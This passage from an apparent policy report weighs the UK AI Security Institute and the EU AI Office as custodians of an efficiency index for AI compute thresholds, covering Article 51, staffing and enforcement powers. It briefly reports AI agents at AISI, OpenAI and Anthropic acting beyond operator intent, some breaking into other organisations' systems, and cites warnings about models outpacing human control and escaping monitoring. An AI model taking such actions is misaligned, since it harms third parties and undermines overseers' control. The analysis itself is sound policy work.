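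The measures announced that day would not change this. The government said it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, and would look at how organisations report serious incidents and near misses. Any resulting duties would fall mostly on the operators of essential services. They would not require a definition of a frontier model, so a compute threshold would have no role in them.

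### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons published on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest case for a British law. The MPs praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but noted that it "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when official and company assessments differ.

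They identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several bear directly on a custodian:

| Gap the committee found | What filling it could do for an index |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Settle which ability the index should track |
| No statutory powers for model access | Let a public body test every relevant model, whatever the company wants |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Put outside checkers where they could also inspect computing records |
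| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Give the state a legal interest in training runs before release |

None of the ten headings mentions computation, which is understandable because the committee was concerned with harm and an index is a technical part of one possible law. But any duty on developers needs a rule about who has to comply, and that rule could use a compute threshold.

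A statutory right to test models would let AISI measure their abilities without a company's permission, but would not give it the training figures that an index also needs. A bill would have to add a right to those records, and preferably to developers' own comparisons of old and new training recipes.

The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and wants to protect both. Compulsion could weaken that cooperation, because company engineers may speak freely to researchers who cannot penalise them but would probably become more guarded if the same researchers could impose legal duties. The committee has reportedly called for a regulator separate from AISI, which would address part of this problem.

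For an index, AISI could choose the tests, run them and calculate the figure, while a separate regulator collected the training records under a statutory power, certified the result and defended it on appeal. AISI would then have no sanctions to apply, so companies would be less cautious with it, but some caution would remain because they would know that its findings could lower the threshold. The arrangement would also require a new body, since no existing regulator is an obvious choice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that no single body coordinates them.

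Jurisdiction limits what either body could do. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. Britain could require developers to supply the data before selling in the country, but a developer that cared little about the British market could refuse, and British users could still get its model if the weights were open.

By custom the government has two months to answer a select committee, so it has until mid-January. Its response so far is indirect. On 30 November Burnham told the committee of senior MPs who question the prime minister that he would take four principles into Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. They are human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that these echoed his committee's report.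 *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

Burnham said independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how the companies manage risk. These experts could also inspect computing records if their terms allowed it. But he presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. A law that could include an indexed threshold is therefore unlikely before late 2027, and even then it might not include one.

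### How free AISI is to publish

AISI works at the centre of government, close to the people with the most interest in its findings. The Cabinet Office is responsible for AI strategy and for spreading the use of AI in the civil service. The new AI Taskforce, which serves the prime minister, is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott, a former AISI director, would run it. In September Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

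These links make ministers more likely to listen to AISI, which is useful for a research body inside government but would be awkward for a custodian. Someone who advises the prime minister's taskforce should not also approve a figure that decides which companies the prime minister's policy affects. Nothing suggests that Leung or Ilott has interfered with a result. But the separation that would prevent it does not exist, and a company appealing against an index could raise doubts about it without proving interference.

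AISI has kept its position under three prime ministers from two parties, and a Labour government gave a director's post to Sunak's former adviser. Burnham publicly credited Sunak with founding it and called it a global asset. By contrast, a new director of the US centre lasted four days, reportedly because of the company he had worked for. British support for AISI rests on convention, however, and Burnham, who abolished a whole department in his first week, could have closed it too.

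AISI has published an unflattering finding about itself. In his September statement, Narayan listed AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. After detecting the incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, then began tightening its test environments. It could have kept the incident quiet for longer to protect its reputation. Still, an unflattering report about its own procedures is easier to publish than one that embarrasses the government or costs a powerful company money.

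The evidence on AISI's independence from companies is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities found by AISI in their own safety documents, and AISI has published comparisons of open and closed models under its own name. But AISI depends on those companies for early access. It has little reason to suppress a serious danger, but more reason to soften its wording, delay publication or leave a model unnamed. An efficiency index would strain this relationship more than safety testing does, because a company can fix a vulnerability but not an index value that makes it subject to the law.

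The letter of 29 November is AISI's most prominent publication. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, with great uncertainty, that if development continued as it was, AI's abilities might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

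AISI's directors put their names to this frank warning, but it is limited evidence that the institute is insulated from ministers. Burnham received it on a Sunday, read parts of it to MPs on the Monday and used it to launch his plans for the G20. The Prime Minister's Office published his statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) ten minutes apart. The finding supported what the prime minister wanted to do that day. AISI has not yet had to publish a number that undermined ministers' policy, on a date they did not choose.

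No rule guarantees that AISI's findings will be published. AISI decides with its department what to release and when. British official statistics appear on dates announced in advance, under a law that limits ministers' influence, but that system does not cover AISI's findings. A statute for an index could adopt the same practice without moving AISI out of the Cabinet Office.

Parliament would be the natural place for a complaint about interference, and AISI has been slow to appear there. On 7 September the business committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs were away for the party conferences. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science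 and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that those officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. The head of a custodian would need to be able to appear alone, because an official sitting beside the minister's staff would find it hard to tell MPs that those staff had asked for a different number.

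## The EU's legal duty to keep its compute threshold up to date

Britain has an institute that could help calculate an efficiency index, but no compute threshold to apply the index to. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold and obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to revise it as technology changes. The threshold has not changed since the Act entered into force more than two years ago.

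### What Article 51 requires

The Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model with "high impact capabilities" is classed as having systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties in testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

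According to the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the compute total includes computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, provided the work took place before release and was meant to make the model more capable. A custodian working for the EU would have to count the same way.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is secondary legislation by which the Commission changes parts of a law within limits the law sets. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and better hardware as examples of developments that could require a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware is usually a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP.

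The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and in a Q&A the European Commission tied systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". That makes the threshold frontier-relative. If ability depends on effective compute, and the most advanced model took C* FLOP to train, a new model trained with C FLOP matches it when

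C × E ≥ C* × E

The efficiency index E cancels out, leaving C ≥ C*. The threshold that the definition implies therefore changes only with the size of the leading training runs, not with efficiency gains that every developer shares.

Efficiency can still matter indirectly, because better methods let a developer build a leading model with less training compute, as Anthropic did in 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold to the American figure of 10^26 FLOP, it would no longer presume that the Claude models trained with less compute than that were among the most advanced.

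### How binding "when necessary" is

The Commission accepts that "shall" makes revision a duty, writing in its *General FAQ* that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Commission also judges when a change is necessary. In a separate FAQ on the whole Act, it describes a yearly review of the list of high-risk uses as an obligation, but the compute threshold only as something it can adapt.

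The European Parliament, the Council of the EU or any member state can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so in 2014 over chemicals that disrupt hormones. A law on biocides had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals, and the Commission missed the deadline. The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015 because the duty was clear, precise and unconditional. The court rejected the Commission's defence that it had to study the economic impact first. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

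A similar case over the compute threshold would be much harder to win, because Article 51 has no deadline. The government suing would have to show that the need for a change was so plain that the Commission could not reasonably deny it, and EU judges generally give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions. The Commission could point out that experts disagree about how fast efficiency is improving, and that some of the Act's own reasons for revision favor raising the threshold while others favor lowering it.

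### From draft to law

The AI Office would probably write the draft. Recital 111 says it should first seek the views of scientists, industry and civil society. Article 97 then requires the Commission to consult experts chosen by each member state. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Once the commissioners adopt the act, they notify Parliament and the Council at the same time.

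Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. To block it, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, while the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population. France and Germany could not block an act without the support of many other governments. Neither institution can change the number in a draft, but either can revoke the Commission's power to make such acts.

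Three months would be quick for drafting and consultation. The normal objection period adds another three, so a new threshold would take at least half a year to become law, or nine months if that period is extended. By then, the efficiency measurement behind it would already be going out of date.

| Time from measurement to law | Efficiency gain at threefold a year | Efficiency gain at sixfold a year |
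|---|---|---|
| 3 months (objection period alone) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 14.7 times |

A quarterly index would not fit this procedure, because each new figure would arrive while Parliament and the Council were still considering the previous one. The Commission could instead adopt one act listing a series of thresholds, each with its own starting date. Developers would know the thresholds well in advance, but they would be based on a forecast of efficiency.

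Replacing the 10^25 threshold with a formula would be legally riskier than amending the number. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the thresholds, and a formula would change them repeatedly without giving Parliament or the Council another chance to object. A cautious lawyer would want the legislature to approve the formula itself.

Amending the AI Act need not take years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which simplifies parts of the Act, and the final text is dated 8 July 2026. The Omnibus amended Article 97 to give the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts, but left Article 51 unchanged.

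Anyone who lowered the threshold would also have to decide how to treat existing models. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The article does not fix the threshold at the level in force when training began, so on a plain reading, a cut to 5 x 10^24 FLOP could bring a model trained with 8 x 10^24 under the extra duties months after its release, unless the delegated act exempted it.

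### Exceptions in both directions

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. According to the Commission's FAQ, the developer may show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a prudent developer would comply while waiting.

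This exception becomes easier to claim as the threshold ages. A model trained with 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP today is likely to be much less capable than the strongest models, so its developer has a good argument for exemption under the Act's definition. The Commission could keep the threshold unchanged and grant many exemptions, which would have much the same effect as raising it. But officials would have to consider each case, and developers would find the outcome harder to predict.

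The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation. The later criteria, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

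Designation could catch an efficient model that a fixed threshold misses. The AI Office could test that model directly, without estimating how much efficiency had improved across the industry. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But designation is optional, and officials have to notice and designate each model individually. Developers also lose the advance notice that a FLOP count gives them.

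### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

No complete count exists of the models above the threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that were probably below the threshold but might not be. Its list ends in mid-2025 and does not count separate versions built on the same training run, so the number of products affected could be larger.

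Epoch counted 33 models, and Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Steady growth between those figures would put the number at roughly 55 to 85 at the end of 2026. This estimate is rough because the two sources count models slightly differently.

Even Epoch's count of 33 models above the threshold is uncertain. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of them, and 12 of those estimates are no higher than 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP. Where developers had disclosed too little, Epoch inferred the computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch used this method to put Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP, so that model could easily be below the threshold.

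An efficiency index could not safely use these inferred figures either, because it would partly measure Epoch's assumptions about efficiency. To turn benchmark scores into FLOP, Epoch had to assume how efficient the developers' methods were. It excluded less efficient models from the comparison because it expected the newer ones to be better.

The Commission should have better data, since developers must notify it and supply the information showing that they meet the condition. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published this list or announced that it has designated a model. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many developers have notified it or how many have received an exemption.

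### Pressure to raise the number

The case for revising the threshold became prominent in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and said it had cost far less to train. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that many models had probably passed the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier ability with less computation. The law firm noted that the Commission could respond to the first development by raising the threshold and to the second by lowering it.

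European companies had a stake in whether the EU raised the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed Mistral Large 2, a French model, among those already above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates it at 2.1 x 10^25 and its predecessor, Mistral Large, at 1.1 x 10^25. Raising the threshold to 2.5 x 10^25 would put both below it and leave only 12 of the 25 models with numerical estimates above it. At 10^26, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain, and Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

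On 30 July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on updating the threshold at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. National governments coordinate on the Act through the Board. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the classification, though Article 52 already allowed this. The Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of digital law. No public account of what it told the governments in September has surfaced.

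That summer the Commission did raise a different threshold, the amount of training compute that its guidelines use to indicate whether a model is general-purpose at all. That classification determines whether the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright apply. The threshold rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10^23 FLOP in the final version, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. The Commission could change it quickly because the guidelines are not legally binding and need no delegated act.

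*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that sorting models by a single quantity, as the compute threshold does, departs from the technology-neutral approach in the rest of the Act. The same objection would apply to an indexed threshold, because indexing changes the number without adding a second measure. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, which would partly meet the objection.

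By February 2026 the Commission had ranked its work on the Act for the year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, and cautioned that a lower priority might not mean that a measure would be dropped for the year. If both accounts are right, the Commission planned to review the threshold while postponing work on the criteria that would help it designate models below it.

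The review did not produce a commitment to change the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, but the Commission had not promised to change it. The threshold was unchanged when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. The consolidated text of the AI Act, current to 27 July, gives 10^25 FLOP and shows no amendment to Article 51.

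No draft delegated act on the threshold has appeared since. The AI Board met again on 18 November. Uuk's summary of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) covers a review of technological developments, driverless vehicles and new rules of procedure, but does not mention the compute threshold. Uuk also reports an open letter from three advocacy groups, which wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their computation. His summary does not mention any request to change the threshold.

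Supporters of a higher threshold still have a practical reason to hurry. Developers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and most of the models on Epoch's list were on the market by then. An increase that took effect before the 2027 deadline could exempt some of them before the extra duties applied. Allowing for the normal objection period, the Commission would have to adopt the increase by early May 2027, or by early February if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

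Raising the threshold tenfold might not reduce the number of models above it for long. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projected a median of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, assuming that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If other companies follow Anthropic in building leading models with smaller runs, fewer models than projected will pass the higher threshold.

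### What an index would do to the EU threshold

An efficiency index would instead lower the threshold. If the index started from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, threefold annual growth in efficiency would have lowered the threshold to 7.6 x 10^23 FLOP by early December 2026, and sixfold growth would have lowered it to 1.5 x 10^23. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP to recognise a general-purpose model, so almost every such model would count as one with systemic risk once the threshold fell that far. This would happen in early 2027 at the sixfold rate and in late 2028 at the threefold rate.

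A frontier-relative rule gives a much higher threshold. When negotiators settled the Act in late 2023, 10^25 FLOP was about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, then the leading model. Half of Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, the largest run on its list, is about 2.3 x 10^26 FLOP, at least 300 times higher than either indexed threshold. The Commission could call either approach an update for algorithmic improvements and hardware. But its reading of the Act favours the frontier-relative rule, so the legislature would probably have to rewrite the definition of high-impact capabilities before an efficiency index could set the threshold.

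The present duty still has some value because it lets the Commission change the threshold without asking Parliament and the Council to pass a new law, and it limits the reasons the Commission can give for a change. An increase meant purely to help European companies could be challenged in court, because the power exists to make the threshold reflect the state of the art. A developer could use the same argument against a cut.

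But the duty has not led the Commission to publish a measurement, choose a method or explain why it has left the threshold unchanged. The only deadline attached to its power to change the threshold is for a report on how it has used that power, due by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the first five-year delegation ends. European standards bodies aren't filling the gap either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked them for any standards on general-purpose models.

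A yearly review like the one for high-risk uses would at least force the Commission to state a position. The legislature could go further and require a new delegated act whenever a certified index had doubled since the last change. A court could then check whether the condition had been met without deciding how fast AI was improving. The biocides case suggests that even this would need an automatic default in case the Commission failed to act. If the index tripled every year, a delay as long as the one over the biocides criteria would leave the threshold about 60 times too high.

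## The EU AI Office's staff, powers and independence

If the Commission decided to measure algorithmic efficiency before revising its 10^25 FLOP threshold, the AI Office would do the work. Developers who sell in the EU must answer the Office's requests for information, whereas they can legally ignore requests from the US centre and AISI. But the Office has fewer technical staff than AISI. It is also part of the Commission, which sets the threshold, promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States.

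### A directorate of the Commission

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, rather than a separate agency. The Commission set it up in 2024. The AI Act treats every mention of the Office as a reference to the Commission, so any figure the Office certified would legally be the Commission's.

The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit enforce the AI Act. The other four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

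The Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit, according to a 2026 parliamentary reply from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, adds that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit in late July. The two enforcement units together had 71 people according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, or about half of the Office.

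The Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts to the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that 38 additional people would begin monitoring companies. These are probably the same posts, since the numbers are so close, which would mean that most of those people have not started work.

### Who could do the measuring

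A custodian needs two dozen specialists, more than half the size of the AI Safety unit. The unit's staff already test models, so it could probably spare four testers and one or two statisticians without stopping its enforcement work, though this is a guess because the Commission publishes no breakdown of skills. That would leave about 18 people to hire, equal to nearly half of the posts planned for 2027.

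The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows that the Office is at least looking for the right skills. The profiles include people with experience in large-scale pretraining, AI model auditors, specialists in chips and training infrastructure, and AI capability forecasters. But the same 40 posts must also cover lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

The contracts are a poor fit for an index that has to run for many years. They last one year at first and can be extended to a maximum of six years. Someone who joined in 2027 to build the base-year models would have to leave by 2033 or get a permanent post by another route. Candidates must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a standard EU selection test. Those conditions exclude most of the world's experienced model trainers, including British ones.

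Low pay also makes recruitment harder. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent advertisements. The top of that range is less than a third of the $400,000 assumed earlier for people who can train large models, and well below AISI's maximum of about $190,000. EU staff pay little tax, so the gaps in take-home pay are smaller. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

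Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Pressure to balance the 27 nationalities slows hiring further. At the time of Transformer's report, the Office had neither a head of AI Safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had taken it by late July 2026.

Several critics have told the Commission that its staffing plans are too small. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Brussels group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither figure includes a team for an efficiency index.

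Money for computing would also be tight. Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million), and by the earlier estimate the full retraining programme would cost more than two-thirds of that. The Commission could instead seek time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that the EU helped fund. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, enough to finish the programme in about three weeks at the speed assumed earlier. The Office would have to compete for time on it with scientists and companies across Europe.

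### The Joint Research Centre and the scientific panel

The Commission could find some of the missing statisticians in its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). JRC staff audit the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, by testing how far the results depend on the index's weights. An efficiency index needs the same check on its choice of benchmarks. The JRC also runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which examines the algorithms of large online platforms. The JRC is not known for training large language models, so it could not supply the engineers for the retraining experiments.

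The JRC's work on diesel cars shows that a good measurement achieves little if nobody has to act on it. By 2011 its researchers had tested diesel cars on the road with portable instruments and published their finding that the cars emitted two to four times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The Commission and national governments were slow to respond, and a scandal broke only in 2015, when American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating software. A European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and the governments for the delay. The JRC had been free to publish, but no rule required anyone to change the limits or the tests in response.

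The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. It has 60 members, and Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. They advise on which models present systemic risk, help develop tests, and can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Office can also appoint them to evaluate a model.

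Panel members would suit the last of the custodian's duties, answering challenges, because a few of them could independently review a disputed calculation under confidentiality obligations. The panel could not produce the index itself, because its members have other jobs and the Commission decides when to call on them.

### What the Commission can demand

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers now range from asking questions to banning the sale of a model. Christoph sets them out article by article.

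| Power | Possible use for an efficiency index | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | Obtain training compute for each model | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary (Article 92) | Measure its ability | None |
| Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | None directly | None |
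| Impose fines (Article 101) | Punish missing or false figures | None |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Refusing an information request can be enough to incur a fine (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that withheld its data to slow an index, as it could under Britain's voluntary system, would therefore risk a substantial fine in the EU.

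The Office can already obtain the most basic figure, the amount of computation used in training, because developers of general-purpose models must record it in their technical documentation and provide that documentation on request. This duty also covers models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, which an index needs to include because efficient training lowers the amount of computation used. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model presents systemic risk, but many of them publish enough information to estimate the figure.

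The Office would find it harder to check a developer's declared compute. Apart from the documentation, the Commission may request only information it needs to judge whether a company is complying with the Act. If a developer declares 9 x 10^24 FLOP, the Office has a reason to ask for the data centre's job records, since a small error would put the model over the threshold. If another developer declares 2 x 10^24, an error of 20% would change none of its duties, so the Office would struggle to justify the same request. But that model might be the most efficient of the year, and then a 20% error in its figure would cause a 20% error in the index.

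Developers' own comparisons of old and new training recipes are probably the best evidence on efficiency, but they would be even harder for the Office to obtain because they have little to do with whether a company has assessed its risks or reported an incident. A legislature that wanted an index could amend Article 91 to allow requests made to update the threshold. Without that change, a developer could ask the EU courts to annul such a request.

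The European Parliament and Council's 2026 simplification law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets the Office inspect premises and impose recurring penalties when it supervises AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The underlying models remain under the separate powers in the table, which do not include inspections. An auditor would therefore have no clear right to enter a data centre and compare its logs with a declared FLOP count, and many of the relevant data centres are in the United States.

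### Models that are not on the EU market

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that sells nothing in the EU has no duty to answer the Office. It is harder to say whether that duty covers a model that a company uses internally or is still testing while it sells other models in the EU.

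The Commission holds that duties on the most advanced models begin with the large pretraining run and last until the model is retired, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, and lawyers have argued that this puts incidents during testing beyond the Commission's reach, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

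For an index, the dispute affects timing more than accuracy. A company's newest methods appear first in models it has not released, such as the one at the end of Anthropic's loss curve. If the index grew sixfold a year and the Office could collect data only at release, nine months after training, its index would be 3.8 times too low and the threshold too high by the same factor. A ruling for the Commission would shorten that delay, but the courts have not yet decided the question.

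### How the Office has used its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The requests covered security against theft and escape, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. No public account mentions questions about training computation or efficiency.

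The Office's first serious test came when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin reported that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

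On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but the Commission has shown that it will ask again when it finds an answer inadequate, which a custodian would have to do often.

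Developers can miss a duty without immediate consequences. Soares wrote in September that the Commission had acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report on an incident in May. That same month, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is too severe a penalty for an inaccurate FLOP figure, so the Commission would have to show that it was willing to impose ordinary fines.

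### Independent of governments, but not of commissioners

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and a similar rule applies to the Commission's staff. A French or German minister who wanted a higher threshold could lobby the AI Office but could not give it an order. Its permanent officials are also hard to dismiss. The director of the US centre who lost his job after four days had no comparable protection.

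The treaties do not protect the AI Office from the commissioners themselves. Before the Commission adopts an important measure, its departments, including those responsible for trade and industry, comment on the draft, and the commissioners then decide together. This process is sensible for policy, but it fails the test for a certified figure because people outside the technical team can change or delay the result. The new contract staff would have less protection than permanent officials, since their managers decide each year whether to extend their contracts.

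The Commission's industrial aims create the most direct conflict of interest. Virkkunen's portfolio is called technological sovereignty, and the AI Office's page lists programmes to spread European AI alongside its enforcement tasks. The largest American developers are already above the threshold, so lowering it would mostly bring in smaller companies, including European ones that the Office is supposed to help. An index that lowered the threshold slowly would suit those companies and make the Office's promotional work easier.

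Trade with the United States is another source of pressure. McNeil notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have angered President Trump. In September 2025 the Commission held back a fine on Google over its advertising business after its trade commissioner reportedly objected, while Brussels was waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. That delay did no lasting harm, but an index needs a publication date that trade officials cannot change.

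The 2026 simplification law increases both the Office's authority and its conflicts. The Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and the Commission gains similar powers over AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems. It may also run a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision, with priority for small and medium-sized firms. These duties will occupy staff who might otherwise measure efficiency.

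Under recital 29 of the same law, the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and this one makes the resources subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Commission's July call for contract staff offered temporary posts.

No commissioner is reported to have altered or withheld one of the Office's technical findings. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that American anger has not stopped enforcement. But the Office's independence has not been seriously tested, because it has published too few findings about named models.

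### The argument for a separate agency

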